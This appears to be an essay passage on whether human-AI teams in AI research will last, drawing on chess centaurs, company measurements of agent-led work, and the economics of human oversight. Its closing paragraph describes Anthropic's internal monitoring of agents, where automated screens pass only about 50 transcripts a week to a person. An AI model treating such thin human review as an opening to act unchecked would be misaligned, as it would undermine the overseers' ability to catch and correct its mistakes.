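OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) looks at tasks that researchers gave to AI agents. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering. That may well be right, but an intervention could mean that a researcher rescued a failing agent, added a request or interrupted needlessly. To measure synergy, OpenAI would have to run the same tasks with agents alone and with researchers who had no agents. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary.

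Anthropic's measure, also from September, tracks who does the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work without human involvement in any of the areas measured. The index doesn't show what the supervisors contributed, so the 26% could include work whose supervisor prevents a serious mistake every day and work whose supervisor approves everything.

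Outside checks on such figures are scarce. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and thought the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised a staff survey for its small size and its wording. Anthropic based the newer index on internal work records, so these criticisms of the survey may not apply to it.

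People seem to contribute mostly by deciding what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions with Claude and found that people typically made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. At OpenAI, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. This division of work is closer to Edwards proposing a plan for his engines to test than to a chess player choosing between two engine moves.

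Even this division may not last. According to gentic.news, Anthropic tested whether models or humans chose the better next step in a research session. The best model beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, a clear but not overwhelming lead. The test doesn't show how well researchers would choose if they could see the model's suggestion.

### Will the team phase be short?

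Some AI company leaders expect the chess result to carry over to other work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared software engineering to chess in an interview summarised in *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering*. He said that demand for engineers might even rise during the centaur phase, but that "the period may be very brief", and he spoke of change over a few years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't expect systems as smart as people in every way by then, but according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, he thinks they can transform the world without that.

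Experts outside the companies disagree about the trend. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see signs that full automation of AI research is coming, while others see the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software.

Chess is a poor precedent for the idea that humans working with AI will outperform AI alone only briefly. Human-engine teams probably still had a small advantage over engines alone in early 2014, nearly 17 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, when engines were already hundreds of rating points stronger than any human. Chess can't confirm Amodei's forecast, which is based on how fast AI is improving.

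Companies face more pressure to remove people from their work than correspondence chess players do. A player can spend weeks on a move without losing anything, but a company that waits weeks for a person's approval may lose the customer. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The Decoder reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. A firm in this position has a reason to cut back on review even if the reviewers improve the code.

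People who expect humans to stay involved often point to chess as well, since millions of people watch humans play and few watch engines. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made this argument in an interview quoted in *Autonomy in chess vs markets* (2024). He expected people to be "extremely disinterested" in things made without humans in the loop. The post's anonymous author replies that chess is entertainment, so its audience decides who plays, but buyers in most markets never see how a supplier works. The author imagines data-labeling firms whose costs are 10% higher because of human oversight. A firm that drops the oversight can charge less and eventually drives the others out, even if most buyers boycott it at first.

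That argument assumes that buyers can judge the quality of the work at no cost. When they can't, they may be paying partly for oversight. Oversight that costs $10 per job is worthwhile if it prevents a $2,000 loss once in every 100 jobs, because it saves an average of $20 per job. If the AI improves until such a loss threatens only one job in 1,000, the same oversight saves $2 per job and costs more than it saves. The need for this kind of trust therefore keeps people employed only while the AI makes expensive mistakes that people can catch.

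Buyers' preference for human work and the need for someone to be responsible may last longer as reasons to use people, because neither depends on people doing the work better. In the advertising study, people who learned that AI had made an advertisement were almost a third less likely to buy the product. This preference protects human work only where sellers have to disclose how they made something. Kahn quotes a litigator whose firm has AI draft its research memos and junior lawyers check them. The junior lawyers are still responsible for the memos' accuracy, as they were when they wrote them. Courts and clients may want a person to hold responsible even when the AI makes fewer mistakes than the lawyers.

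But a person can be responsible for work without being able to check it. A chess player sees every move the engine proposes. In August 2026, according to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and an automated monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions that month. A second automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person.
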